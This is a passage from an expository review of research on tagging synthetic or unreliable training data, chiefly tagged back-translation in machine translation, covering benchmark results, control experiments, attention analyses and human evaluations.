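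The model then answered questions about the new people. The questions carried no tags, so any difference had to come from what the model had learned from the definitions. It did better on people defined under the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the differences "small but significant" over 20 runs, each with new random tags and aliases. The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. Training loss was almost identical for both sets of definitions, which suggests that the model memorised both but made less use of the set without the reliable tag.

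When a tag was right only half the time in the first stage, it made no difference. When it was right 95% of the time, the model followed the tag more than the evidence. False definitions under the mostly reliable tag influenced its answers more than true definitions under the mostly unreliable one. This effect became noticeable only at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It weakened with more examples per training step, but overall accuracy also fell.

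Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no conclusive explanation. They did find that after the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions, training on a definition with the reliable tag would push the weights in a direction closer to the one in which training on related questions would push them.

These results suggest that if much of a synthetic corpus is wrong, tagging it could also reduce what a model learns from the part that is right. The second-stage definitions were all true, yet the model used fewer of those with the unreliable tag. On the direct question about names, however, the unfamiliar tag led to better answers than the reliable tag. That might mean that a tag's bad track record reduces learning more than a good one increases it, which would favour tagging only the poor data. But the reliable tag did better when the researchers merged the two stages into one,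 which is closer to how developers normally train on mixed data.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) showed in *Formality is Favored* that a source can lose influence because other text disagrees with it, even if it makes no false statements. They trained LLaMA-2-7B, an open model from Meta, on conflicting biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each biography opened with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, they added biographies that named no newspaper and agreed with one of the groups. They found that the model favoured neither group on people without added biographies when the added ones supported both groups equally, but came to favour one group's version when most of them agreed with that group. At a ratio of nine to one, this preference kept growing until about the tenth pass through the data.

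The same researchers found that the text itself can serve as a tag. Without any source names, the model preferred facts in newspaper style over conflicting facts in the style of a novel 64% of the time, and correctly spelled text over misspelled text 60% of the time. Extra training data that agreed with the novels nine times out of ten reversed the preference for newspaper style. A model may therefore already discount sloppy text to some extent, so an explicit tag would add less there than on fluent machine-written text, which lacks these cues.

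### Corrupted tokens as targets and as context

A tag can change how a model predicts a poor example or how it uses that example to predict something else. Ordinary language model training combines the two, because each token is first a target to predict and then context for later tokens. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) separated these roles by corrupting about 10% of the tokens in real text only as targets, only as context, or as both.

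The researchers compared two kinds of wrong token. A random replacement could be any entry in the vocabulary. For a predictable replacement, they picked a word that a small language model ranked between 10th and 50th most likely to follow the preceding text. In "The doctor examined the patient", a random replacement for "examined" might be "volcano" and a predictable one "arrived". A model trained on clean text had an average loss of 4.0 on the original tokens, 6.6 on the predictable replacements and 17.4 on the random ones.

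The researchers trained GPT-2-large on 9 billion tokens and measured damage as the increase in loss on clean text. Predictable and random replacements did similar damage when they served as both targets and context, but predictable ones did less damage than random ones as targets alone and more as context alone. The pattern held for a second model family at sizes from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, and for further training of pretrained models.

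A likely reason is that a model can learn to ignore a random token because it is obviously wrong, but a plausible wrong word looks like a correct one, so the model can only learn to rely less on context in general. This explanation would also fit Caswell and colleagues' suspicion that noise in back-translated sentences works as a crude tag.

Yuan and colleagues tested two remedies for predictable replacements, both using exact knowledge of which tokens were wrong. The first removed the wrong tokens from the loss, so the model still read them but no longer learned to predict them, and it recovered none of the damage. The second kept the wrong tokens in the loss and added a learned flag to each one's input vector, which the model could use when predicting later tokens. When every token was marked as reliable at test time, the flag recovered 39% of the damage in one model and 41% in another.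 Flags on randomly chosen tokens recovered nothing, as expected from the theory, because they carry no information.

Machine-generated text behaved much like predictable replacements. Yuan and colleagues had a model overwrite 32-token stretches of human documents, with the human text resuming after each stretch. The generated stretches did less damage than random tokens in the same places when used as targets, but more when used as context. When used as both, they did less damage than random tokens. With one generation method, they increased loss by 0.009, compared with 0.028 for random tokens.

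In back-translation, machine text serves only as context. Yuan and colleagues did not test translation, but if their results apply there, errors in synthetic inputs can do harm even though the model never learns to write them. Translation training already leaves the source out of the loss, but this would not prevent the harm. A tag on the input marks the machine text as context, the role in which it would do harm. This agrees with the finding of Caswell and colleagues that tagging forward translations, where the machine text is the target, made no substantial difference.

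The parallel with back-translation is imperfect because a back-translation system writes the source sentence after reading the human target. Its output is designed to fit what the model must predict next, unlike the overwritten stretches. In a further experiment, Yuan and colleagues varied how well replacements fitted the text before and after them. Replacements that fitted the preceding text better did more damage as context only when they did not suit what followed. Back-translated sentences may therefore do less harm than the overwritten stretches, except where they are mistranslated.

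The results also don't show that synthetic outputs are safe to use as training targets. Lower damage means that the model still predicts human text fairly well on average. A consistent fault in the targets can have little effect on that average and still appear in the model's output, as the lower fluency ratings for forward translation suggest. In machine-written documents, every token is both target and context, and a single tag at the start cannot mark which words are wrong.

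### From artificial data to real text

Controlled experiments can show that an effect exists and identify its cause. The random flags, for example, rule out the explanation that any extra input vector would have helped. The size of an effect is much harder to generalize, because it can change abruptly with model size and the data mixture. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with real web pages, without tags. When biographies made up 20% of the data, a model with 70 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts, even after about 3,000 exposures. Recall began to rise steadily only when the share exceeded 30%.

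More exposures had helped in the junk experiments, where the model had almost nothing to learn from the rest of the data. Real web text competes for a model's limited capacity, and Gu and colleagues argue that the model stores a set of facts only if this reduces the total loss more than learning something else would. Discarding data can even improve recall. A larger model recalled almost nothing after training on all 1.28 million biographies, but after training on a random 56% of them, it recalled about 40% of the facts in the full set, because each remaining person appeared more often. With 62.5% of the biographies, recall was again close to zero. Tests of tags could give opposite results on either side of such a threshold, and results from a small model may not hold for a large one.

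The source of a short text is also harder to identify when the text is artificial. Five words of English often indicate the topic and style, but five words from one of 32 arbitrary grammars give little evidence of which grammar produced them. The prompt lengths at which tags stopped doing harm in the grammar experiments therefore don't translate directly to ordinary prompts. More detailed tags may also have a different effect on real text. The most detailed tags did the most harm in the grammar experiments, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that fine-grained metadata sped up pretraining on real text, while coarse metadata made no noticeable difference.

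## Tagged back-translation in machine translation benchmarks

The first large test of a provenance tag on real text was in machine translation. It came from a disagreement about why damaged training sentences had improved a translation system.

### Why damaged sentences helped

In *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018), Sergey Edunov and colleagues compared several ways of generating the synthetic source sentences for back-translation. They started with 5.2 million natural English-German pairs and added 24 million German news sentences with machine-generated English sources. The usual method was beam search, which looks for the most probable translation. They also tried sampling, in which the reverse model draws each word at random according to its probability, and adding noise to beam search output. To add noise, they deleted words with probability 0.1, replaced words with a filler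 with probability 0.1, and moved words by up to three positions. One noised sentence read "conflicting BLANK interpretations BLANK are of not BLANK based on the political debate."

Noised and sampled back-translations contain more errors than plain beam search output, but they made better training data. Over five test sets, BLEU averaged 31.00 with natural pairs alone, 31.78 with beam search output added, 33.43 with noised output added and 33.51 with sampled output added.

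Edunov and colleagues credited the diversity of the sampled and noised output. Beam search looks for the most likely wording, so its English is more regular than human English. A simple language model trained on human English had a perplexity of 72 on beam search output, 75 on human text, 500 on sampled output and more than 2,800 on noised output. The translation model also fit the beam search pairs very quickly, which the researchers took to mean that it had little more to learn from them. They argued that varied or scrambled input provides a stronger training signal and prepares the model for natural changes in wording and word order.

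The benefit depended on a reasonably good reverse model. When the researchers cut the natural data to 80,000 pairs, the reverse model scored only 13.5 BLEU, and sampling did worse than beam search.

They also varied how often the natural pairs appeared in training. Systems trained with plain beam search output improved a lot when natural pairs appeared more often, but systems trained with sampled or noised output didn't need the extra natural pairs. The researchers again attributed this to the weak training signal in beam search output. It could also be that the model couldn't tell the plain synthetic sentences from natural ones, and needed more natural pairs to offset the influence of the synthetic ones.

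### A token in place of noise

In August 2019, at a machine translation conference in Florence, Caswell and two Google colleagues offered a different explanation. One of the colleagues was David Grangier, who had co-written the 2018 study. They argued that noise helps mainly by showing the model which sentences are synthetic. In their view, back-translated pairs teach a model useful things, especially about the target language, but also amplify the biases of machine translation. If noise is only a marker, a single reserved token should work as well, without destroying any information.

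They tested this on three language pairs with very different amounts of data:

- English to German, with 5.0 million natural pairs and either 24 million or 216.5 million synthetic ones
- English to Romanian, with 0.6 million natural pairs and 2.2 million synthetic ones
- English to French, with 41 million natural pairs and 39 million synthetic ones

The noised systems used the same noise as the 2018 study. At test time, every system received ordinary untagged sentences. The table gives BLEU scores, averaged over the 2013–2018 test sets for German and the 2008–2015 test sets for French.

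| Training data | German (24M synthetic) | Romanian | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pairs only | 32.05 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| With plain back-translation | 33.12 | 32.6 | 29.2 |
| With noised back-translation | 34.70 | 32.0 | 33.8 |
| With tagged back-translation | 34.83 | 33.0 | 34.1 |
| With tag and noise together | 34.52 | – | – |

In German, the tag added 1.7 points to plain back-translation. The tagged system beat the plain one on all nine test sets from 2010 to 2018, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. Adding noise did almost as well, as did a milder version that only shuffled the words, which scored 34.57. With all 216.5 million synthetic pairs, the tagged system averaged 35.42 and the noised one 35.17. Caswell and colleagues report no result for plain back-translation at this size, so the benefit of marking the data at that scale is unknown.

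They also report only one score per setting, with no human ratings and no estimate of how much scores vary between training runs. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) compared automatic scores with human judgements on 6,530 pairs of translation systems. They estimated that people prefer the system with the higher BLEU score only half the time when the gap is 0.27 points, 65% of the time at 1.06 points and 75% at 1.79. Agreement was much higher when one system was an improved version of the other, reaching about 90% at 2 points. People would therefore probably prefer the tagged German system to the plain one, but the gap of 0.13 between tagging and noising is too small to show which is better.

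The Romanian result is weaker than it looks in the table. Tagging beat plain back-translation by only 0.4 points on the test set. On the development set, which the researchers used to choose the final version of each model, plain back-translation scored higher, 31.6 to 30.5. Noise had a clearer effect, lowering Romanian scores by 0.6 points on the test set and 1.7 on the development set. With so little natural data, the model may have needed the words that the noise removed.

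French shows the largest gap between tagged and plain back-translation, at 4.9 points, but the French runs are also the least reliable. Plain back-translation lowered the score on the 2014 test set by 8 points, a surprisingly large drop. The tagged system scored 34.4, 42.7 and 39.8 on the 2013, 2014 and 2015 test sets, while Edunov and colleagues had reached 36.1, 43.8 and 40.9 with sampling. The system trained on natural pairs alone was also weaker than theirs in 2013, by 1.8 points, but about equal in 2015. Caswell and colleagues suspected that they had made a mistake or used poor settings. They had not tuned the French models, had run each only once and, unlike Edunov and colleagues, had not filtered the natural pairs. They also raised the possibility that sampling works better than noise when data is plentiful.

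### Testing whether noise acts as a tag

Even if tagging back-translated text improves translation as much as adding noise to it, the two could help for different reasons. Caswell and colleagues therefore ran several controls on English-German to test whether noise works as a tag.

The first experiment added noise to natural data, with no synthetic pairs. Noising every English sentence lowered the score from 28.1 to 25.6 on the 2017 test set and from 22.4 to 21.2 on the 2012 one. These losses are small for a model that never saw a well-formed English sentence in training. Noising a fifth of the sentences lowered the score by at most 0.2 points. Noise is therefore suitable as a marker, because it left most of the information intact and did not improve results on natural data, as a pure diversity effect might have.

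Next they trained on synthetic pairs alone, with no natural pairs to distinguish them from. Plain pairs averaged 31.20 and noised pairs 30.28. If noise helped by making the data more diverse, the noised pairs should have scored higher. However, a model trained only on noised input first sees clean sentences in the test. That mismatch could hide a benefit from diversity, which makes the control less decisive.

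The most informative control added noise to both the natural and the synthetic sentences, so that noise no longer distinguished the two. The average fell to 32.07, about the same as with no synthetic data and a point below plain back-translation. Tagging the synthetic sentences raised it to 33.53, a gain of 1.5 points, close to the 1.6 points that noise had added to plain back-translation in the main experiment. The amount of noise was the same with and without the tag, so diversity cannot explain the difference.

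Combining the tag with noise also brought no gain over the tag alone. This fits the theory that a tag adds little when the input already reveals its source. The researchers report no run with randomly assigned tags, which would have tested whether an extra token has an effect of its own.

These controls are good evidence about noise, but they do not cover sampling, which had done slightly better than noise in 2018. Edunov and colleagues had also tried restricting sampling to the ten most likely words at each step. The output had a perplexity of 87, close to the 75 of human text, so it was much less conspicuous than noised text. This method still scored 32.94, which was 1.2 points above beam search. *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) describes a similar result for German and English, in which choosing at random from the 50 best translations of each sentence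 worked better than always taking the best one. Since such sentences carry no obvious mark of their origin, variety may also help, even if it does not explain the effect of shuffling and deleting words.

### Repeated rounds of back-translation

A better translation system can produce better synthetic data, which can train a better system. Caswell and colleagues tested whether tagging the synthetic data affects this cycle. They used Romanian because its smaller data set made the experiment feasible.

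1. The tagged English-to-Romanian model translated English news into Romanian.
2. The researchers used these pairs, mixed with natural ones, to train a new Romanian-to-English model. Its test score was 37.3, compared with 31.9 for the original reverse model.
3. The new model back-translated the Romanian news again, and the researchers trained plain, noised and tagged English-to-Romanian systems on the result.

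| Back-translation | Original, development / test | Repeated, development / test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 31.6 / 32.6 | 31.3 / 32.8 |
| Noised | 29.9 / 32.0 | 31.2 / 32.6 |
| Tagged | 30.5 / 33.0 | 31.4 / 33.4 |

The noised system gained an average of 1.0 point across both sets and the tagged system gained 0.7, while the plain system lost 0.1. Caswell and colleagues suggest that a model that can separate the two sources benefits from better synthetic data without being harmed by its remaining faults, whereas both good and bad back-translations confuse a model trained on unmarked data.

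The evidence for this is weak. Much of the improvement came on the development set, where the noised and tagged systems had started with lower scores. On the test set, plain back-translation gained 0.2 points, noised 0.6 and tagged 0.4. Even the tagged system gained little from a reverse model that had improved by more than 5 points. In German, repeating the cycle with tags neither helped nor hurt. The researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from so few experiments with such small effects.

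### Tags on forward translation

A tag should be especially useful in forward translation, where the machine's errors are in the target sentence. The source sentence is human text whether or not the translation is synthetic, so the model can treat synthetic targets differently only if they are tagged.

Caswell and colleagues found that tagging did not help forward translation, and the tagged version often scored about 0.2 points lower than the untagged one. In German, both versions did worse than natural pairs alone. In Romanian, forward translation was about as good as back-translation, and using both raised the test score to 33.9, the best Romanian result in the study. Tagging made no difference to that combination.

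Abdulmumin, Galadanci and Isa (2020), in *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training*, reached the same result with far less data. They trained an English-to-German model on 153,000 natural pairs, had it translate 400,000 English sentences, and retrained it on both sets. This forward translation roughly doubled the weak model's score, from 10.25 to 20.98 without tags and 21.02 with them. They did not consider the 0.04-point difference significant.

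One possible reason is that the synthetic translations come from a model trained on the same natural pairs. They are mostly what the new model would have produced anyway, so tagging their origin changes its predictions very little. There may also have been a difference that BLEU did not capture. For example, a tag might reduce the loss of fluency that Bogoychev and Sennrich found with forward translation without affecting word overlap much.

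### Later results from other groups

Several groups have reported gains from tags since 2019, mostly on languages with little natural data. In *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019), the tagged system beat plain back-translation by 1.88 BLEU on a small English-German data set. Tagging also gave a small but consistent improvement of almost 1 point in a controlled setting, according to a footnote in *The Source-Target Domain Mismatch Problem in Machine Translation* (2019).

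Competition systems also used tags, though their effect is harder to isolate there. *Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2019) used four tags: two for different collections of natural pairs, one for forward translation and one for back-translation. After three rounds of generating synthetic data, the system won in both directions on BLEU and in the human evaluation. It also combined several models and reranked the candidate translations, so the win is only weak evidence that the tags helped.

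*The USYD-JD Speech Translation System for IWSLT2021* (Ding, Wu and Tao, 2021) describes a system entered by the University of Sydney and the Chinese company JD that translates Swahili speech into English text. Tagged back-translation raised its score on the official validation set from 38.2 to 40.1. The same step added 10 million English sentences, which the researchers had selected to suit the task from a pool of 30.5 million. They report no run with the same sentences untagged, so the 1.9-point gain can't be attributed to the tag alone.

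In a separate Facebook entry, *Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2020) directly compared systems trained with and without a tag for the collection that each sentence pair came from. Tags added 0.9 points for Tamil to English and 0.5 for English to Tamil. For Inuktitut, an Inuit language of northern Canada, they changed the score by −0.1 in one direction and not at all in the other. The researchers tried every tag, and no tag, on the validation set and reported the best score on that same set, which favours the tagged systems. For Tamil, the best of these options was no tag. The comparison did not involve back-translation, so the results concern tags for the origin of parallel text in general.

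### One tag or several

A developer with several kinds of synthetic data can give them all one tag or give each kind its own. Caswell and colleagues tried a different tag for each of ten years of German news, and the resulting model performed no better or worse than the one with a single tag.

*No Language Left Behind* (2022), from Meta's project to translate between some 200 languages, found a small benefit from separate tags for different kinds of supplementary data. The researchers used three kinds: mined text (sentence pairs that software had matched up across the web), back-translations from a neural model, and back-translations from older statistical systems. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with no tags, with one tag for all three kinds, and with a tag for each. They measured quality in chrF++, which resembles BLEU but mainly counts overlapping sequences of characters. In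 the table, "very low" means the languages with the least data.

| Tags | From English, all | From English, very low | Into English, all | Into English, very low | Between other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.9 | 54.8 | 48.4 | 40.8 |
| One shared tag | 44.0 | 34.2 | 55.5 | 50.5 | 40.7 |
| Separate tags | 44.2 | 34.0 | 55.9 | 50.9 | 41.1 |

A single tag added more than 2 chrF++ points for the languages with the least data, both from and into English. It added 0.7 points from English and 0.4 into English for languages with plenty of data, and made no difference for translation between languages other than English. Separate tags raised the overall averages by a further 0.2 to 0.4 points. In human evaluations of other changes to the model, the same researchers found that people could often detect a gain of 0.5 points and almost always a gain of 1 point. By that standard,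 people should notice the gain from a single tag for the languages with the least data, but probably not the further gain from separate tags. Some of the improvement may come from marking the mined pairs, which are often mismatched but not machine-written.

The two results on separate tags are compatible. The German news sentences from different years had all gone through the same kind of back-translation, so the year carried little information about errors in the source. The three kinds of data in the Meta experiment had different faults, so separate tags gave the model information about how reliable each sentence was. On the language pairs with both kinds of back-translation, the statistical systems scored 26.2 chrF++ into English and the neural model 54.8.

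## How the tag changes what a translation model does

Researchers have studied how translation models use a provenance tag by measuring how much the models attend to it, adding it to test sentences that would not normally have one, and scoring test sentences separately by the language they were originally written in. They needed these tests because BLEU gains alone don't show how a model uses the tag.

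### Attention to the tag

A translation model produces each output word from a weighted mix of information about the source tokens. The weights, known as attention, add up to 1, so attention spread evenly over 20 tokens would give each one 0.05. Caswell and colleagues divided the attention on the first source token by this even share. They gave each English-German model test sentences in the format of its synthetic training data, so the tagged model received tagged sentences. The ratio was 0.28 for plain back-translation, where the first token is an ordinary word, and 5.31 for tagged back-translation, where it is the tag.

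The researchers' table also lists 5.31 for the last token of the sentence in the tagged model, so one of the two figures may be a copying error. Their attention maps, which come from a different layer, also show heavy attention to the tag, but this does not prove that the tag changes the translation.

They also measured how widely each model spread its attention while translating ordinary untagged sentences, on a scale from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (perfectly even). The plain back-translation model scored 0.455, the model without synthetic data 0.504 and the tagged model 0.597. In the plain model, attention went mostly from each word to the one in the same position, which could indicate word-for-word translation. The tagged model had trained on the same synthetic sentences but did not show this pattern on untagged input. The measure is only loosely related to translation quality. A model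 trained with both the tag and noise scored 0.491 but translated nearly as well as the tagged model.

### Adding the tag to ordinary sentences

Caswell and colleagues added the tag to natural test sentences to see whether it would bring back synthetic behaviour in their largest English-German model. Average BLEU on the 2013–2017 test sets fell from 33.2 to 30.3. The translations were still usable, so the model had not learned to ignore the source sentence whenever it saw the tag.

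With the tag, the output also became more like the synthetic data. Machine translation often copies source words unchanged, and the share of output words that also appeared in the source rose from 8.9% to 10.7% with the tag, close to the 11.4% in the synthetic training pairs. The share of output in English instead of German rose from 1.2% to 2.7%. For a test sentence beginning "As the Reverend Martin Luther King Jr. said", the model correctly put the German verb at the end without the tag, but with the tag it wrote "Wie sagte der Reverend", which reads like the start of a question.

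Even without the tag, the copying rate was well above the 5.9% in the natural training pairs. This could be leakage, or the news test sentences may contain more names, which a translator would also copy. The copying rate of a model trained without synthetic data would help distinguish these explanations, but Caswell and colleagues do not report it.

### Original and translated test sentences

For years, the standard news test sets mixed two kinds of sentence pair. In some, the source was originally written in that language and the reference is a human translation of it. In others, the source is a human translation. Both kinds count as natural data because people wrote them, but most users want to translate original text.

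Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020), in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, scored the two kinds separately. They trained models on 5.2 million English-German or 32.8 million English-French natural pairs, and added 25 million sentences back-translated with beam search. The table shows the average change in BLEU across all their test sets, compared with a model trained on natural pairs alone.

| Direction | Original source, plain | Original source, tagged | Translated source, plain | Translated source, tagged |
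|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | −1.5 | +0.2 | +4.0 | +3.1 |
| English to German | −3.9 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +2.4 |
| French to English | −4.6 | −0.4 | +0.7 | +1.0 |
| English to French | −6.5 | +0.9 | +3.1 | +1.6 |

Plain back-translation lowered the score on original text in every direction and every year. The largest drop was 12.1 points, for English to French in 2014. It raised the score on translated text by as much as 10.4 points, for German to English in 2018. A combined score can therefore hide a large loss on original text, which matters most to users.

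With tags, the score on original text matched or exceeded the baseline in 24 of 32 cases, and the largest loss was 1.0 point. French to English was the only direction with no gain on original text in any year. Tagging also reduced the improvement on translated text in two of the four directions.

These results help explain the 8-point drop that Caswell and colleagues saw on the 2014 English-French test set with plain back-translation. Marie and colleagues also found an overall drop of 3.1 points on that test set, which combined the loss of 12.1 on original text with a gain of 6.1 on translated text.

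They then repeated the test of adding the tag to the input. On original text, the tag lowered the score on all eight test sets, by 2.0 to 11.1 points. On translated text, it raised the score on six of the eight, by 0.8 to 3.6 points. The 2.9-point loss that Caswell and colleagues measured on mixed test sets may therefore be an average of two opposite effects.

Marie and colleagues conclude that the tag helps the model recognise translated input. Riley, Caswell and colleagues (2019), in *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT*, found the same pattern but interpreted the tag as a label for the output. They assumed that the target side of ordinary bitext is usually a translation, whereas the target side of a back-translated pair is original text. On this view, adding the tag prompts the model to produce text that reads as if it were originally written in the target language. In their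 English-French model, the tag lowered BLEU from 40.8 to 38.4 on test data with original sources and translated references, and raised it from 47.5 to 49.8 on test data with original references.

Both interpretations predict these scores, because every tagged training pair has both a machine-translated source and an original target. A lower score means worse translations if the tag misleads the model about its input, but if the tag changes the style of the output, it may mean only that the translations match a translated reference less closely. Caswell and colleagues found extra copying and English output, which suggests that at least some of the loss in quality is real.

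### Very little bitext and very large synthetic sets

Marie and colleagues also tested a setting with little bitext, using 200,000 natural pairs and 1 million synthetic ones. Plain back-translation improved scores by 0.7 to 12.4 points on original source text and by 2.1 to 21.1 on translated source text. The researchers call the further effect of the tag negligible. They suggest that these poor back-translations did not resemble human translations closely enough to cause the earlier problem.

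On original text, the tag beat plain back-translation on every test set in three of the four directions, with average gains of 1.3 points for English to German, 1.0 for German to English and 1.7 for French to English. For English to French, the tag made no difference on average to the score on original text and lowered the score on translated text by 1.0 point, so the overall score fell in all seven years, by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

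Calling the effect "negligible" is fair only in comparison with the plentiful-bitext setting, where the tag raised scores by 4.6 points on original English-German text and 7.3 on English-French. Each figure comes from a single trained model, so the English-French losses could be due to chance. The gains in the other directions are less likely to be due to chance because they appear in every year, although test sets scored with the same model are not independent evidence. A developer with little bitext therefore has reason to try a tag and check the result for each language direction.

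In the setting with plentiful bitext, the researchers also increased the synthetic data to 150 million sentences, or to all 76.6 million available for English to French. Plain back-translation then did even more damage, with a loss of 17.6 points on original English-French text in 2014. Tags prevented most of the damage. On original text, the tagged models averaged 0.7 points below the baseline for German to English and 1.0 below for French to English, but were about level with it for English to German and 1.0 above for English to French. Apart from English to French, tagged models did better on original text with 25 million synthetic sentences than with 150 million, so the amount of synthetic data still matters with tagging.

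### What human judges preferred

All of these comparisons rely on BLEU. Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2019) had already questioned whether BLEU could decide such comparisons in *On The Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems Trained With Back-Translation*. At the time, some researchers suspected that back-translation helped only when the input was itself a translation, because such input resembles the synthetic training sentences.

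To test this, Edunov and colleagues needed original and translated sources with the same content. They took original sentences with human translations and had professional translators put the translations back into the original language. They could then score a system's output for both versions of a sentence against the same reference. For English to German, a system trained on natural pairs alone scored 33.7 on the original version and 39.7 on the translated one. A system with back-translation scored 32.3 and 39.2. Both systems scored higher on the translated version, by a similar margin, and the other three directions showed the same pattern. A special advantage on translated input therefore can't explain the gains from back-translation.

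The researchers then asked professional translators to rate how correct and complete each translation was on a scale from 1 to 100, with three ratings per sentence. They standardised the ratings so that 0 was each rater's average. The results for original text were as follows.

| Direction | BLEU, natural pairs only | BLEU, with back-translation | Human score, natural pairs only | Human score, with back-translation |
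|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 33.7 | 32.3 | −0.18 | −0.05 |
| German to English | 40.3 | 38.6 | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| English to Russian | 31.3 | 31.9 | −0.66 | −0.35 |
| Russian to English | 43.8 | 41.2 | −0.37 | −0.12 |

Back-translation lowered BLEU in three of the four translation directions, but human raters scored its output higher in all four. They also preferred it on translated text, though by smaller margins.

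Fluency seems to account for much of this preference. When native speakers compared 100 pairs of English-German outputs without seeing the source, they found the back-translation system more fluent in 50 cases and the other system more fluent in 33. The researchers also trained one language model on each system's output. The two models predicted human translations about equally well, with perplexities of 36.8 and 37.2, but on original German text the model trained on the back-translation system's output did much better (57.4 compared with 82.2). When the source is original text, BLEU compares the output with a human translation, so it does not capture improvements that make the output more like original text. *APE at Scale and its Implications on MT Evaluation Biases* (2019) reports a similar conflict for a program that rewrites machine translations in a more natural style. Human ratings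 rose in every case, but BLEU fell when the references were translations.

The scores from Marie and colleagues fit this explanation. In the test sets from 2014 to 2018, the references for the translated half were original text. Earlier sets also contained text from third languages, for which both the source and the reference are translations. On translated source text, plain back-translation changed the German-to-English score by less than 1 point in each year from 2010 to 2013, but raised it by 5.5 to 10.4 points on the test sets from 2014 onwards. The gain therefore seems to depend more on an original reference than on a translated source.

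*Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (Graham and Haddow, 2019) recommended leaving pairs with translated sources out of future test sets, and the main annual translation competition did so from 2019. This makes the input more like what users enter, but it also means that every reference is a translation. BLEU can score fluent output too low on such a test set, so developers still need human ratings or another measure of fluency.

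Part of the original concern remains. Edunov and colleagues showed that back-translation can improve the translation of original text even when BLEU falls, and Bogoychev and Sennrich's raters preferred it for fluency. But Edunov and colleagues' English-German system and Bogoychev and Sennrich's study both used sampled back-translations, and sampling, like noise, may mark sentences as synthetic. Marie and colleagues used beam search, which leaves fewer such marks, and their English-German models lost more on original text, an average of 3.9 BLEU points compared with 1.4 for Edunov and colleagues. Nobody collected human ratings for the 12-point loss in English to French, but a drop that large is unlikely to come from style alone.

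Better fluency doesn't guarantee better accuracy. On original French text, Bogoychev and Sennrich's raters gave back-translation 4.15 out of 5 for preserving meaning and the baseline 4.18, a difference that was not statistically significant. None of these studies had people compare tagged with untagged back-translation, so the evidence for the tag itself comes from BLEU and measures such as the copying rate.

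### Differences in subject matter

Original and translated text differ in subject as well as style. For example, English-language newspapers report more on American politics, and French-language ones report more on local elections in Quebec. A tag for back-translated data therefore also indicates which country's news a sentence probably came from.

Bogoychev and Sennrich tested how well a model can infer a text's original language from the source sentence alone. They trained a French-to-English model on both forward and back-translations and began each target sentence with a token for the original language, which the model had to predict before translating. It predicted the token correctly for about 69% of test sentences. People had written all of these sentences, so the model could not have relied only on machine errors. The source sentence therefore contains some of the information a tag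 would provide.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Language Coverage Bias for Neural Machine Translation*, argue that differences in subject matter can harm translation. They used language models to estimate the original language of each sentence pair in a bitext collection, then trained one Chinese-to-English system on the half most likely to be Chinese in origin and another on the half most likely to be English. Six people compared the outputs on 500 sentences, preferring the Chinese-origin system for 37% and the English-origin system for 21%. The English-origin system tended to leave out important content, especially names. For example, it translated a sentence about the hairy crabs of Bacheng, a Chinese town, without mentioning the crabs or the town.

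Back-translation adds text from the target language, so it could make this problem worse. In the same study, it lowered the German-to-English BLEU score from 41.4 to 38.1, and tagging the synthetic sentences restored it to 41.5. The test sources were all original text, so this loss closely matches those that Marie and colleagues found. Tagging forward translations, which start from source-language text, lowered the average score by 0.6 points. In bitext with no machine-made sentences, tagging the pairs that originated in the target language raised the average over six directions from 33.5 to 34.3. The omissions support the explanation based on subject matter, but BLEU doesn't separate improvements in content from improvements in style.

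### Tags for natural-sounding output

If a tag can make a model reproduce the style of one part of its training data, a developer can use the tag to get that style. Riley and colleagues wanted a model to translate original English into French that reads like original French. No training pairs have original text on both sides, so they trained a classifier to distinguish original from translated French, using machine translations as examples of translated text. They tagged the pairs whose French side the classifier judged to be original, then added the same tag to English sentences at inference.

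On original English text, the untagged baseline scored 43.9 BLEU, while the tagged model scored 44.6 without the tag at inference and 41.5 with it (the natural style). Bilingual raters ranked the outputs differently for preserving meaning, giving the baseline 4.51 out of 6 and the tagged model 4.67 without the tag and 4.72 with it. In a separate fluency comparison, they preferred the natural style in 31.9% of cases and the baseline in 26.6%. Agreement between raters was low, so the fluency result is weak evidence, but the natural style's lower BLEU score clearly did not reflect a loss of meaning. For "tax free", the baseline wrote the literal "libre d'impôt", while the natural style gave "pas imposable", which is more usual in French documents.

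The approach did not improve BLEU for English to German, where the researchers had about 5 million pairs instead of 41 million. They did not collect human ratings for German. They also tried tagging French sentences by their length relative to the English, expecting this to separate original from translated text. The tag had the opposite effect on BLEU from what they expected, and choosing the wrong setting lowered BLEU by more than 7 points. A tag can therefore take on a meaning that the developer did not intend.

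In *A Natural Diet*, Freitag, Vilar and colleagues (2022) used separate tags for original and translated target text, in addition to ordinary tagged back-translation. For German to English, using the tag for original text lowered BLEU from 36.4 to 31.8 when the German sources were original text, but raised it from 45.4 to 46.3 when the English references were. People who saw only the English output preferred the tagged system in 44.6% of cases and the baseline in 26.1%. For English to German, the figures were 33.3% and 25.4%. In one example, the baseline produced "the number of victims will increase", while the tagged system produced "the death toll will rise".

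Professional translators also marked the errors in about 1,000 sentences per direction. The tagged system made fewer minor errors in both directions, but major errors rose from 113 to 132 for English to German and from 55 to 75 for German to English. When major errors were weighted five times as heavily as most minor ones, the tagged system was slightly better into German and worse into English. In English output, awkward phrasing became less common, but mistranslations rose from 10 to 23 and omissions from 9 to 23. A monolingual comparison can't detect such errors, because a sentence that omits part of the source may still read well.

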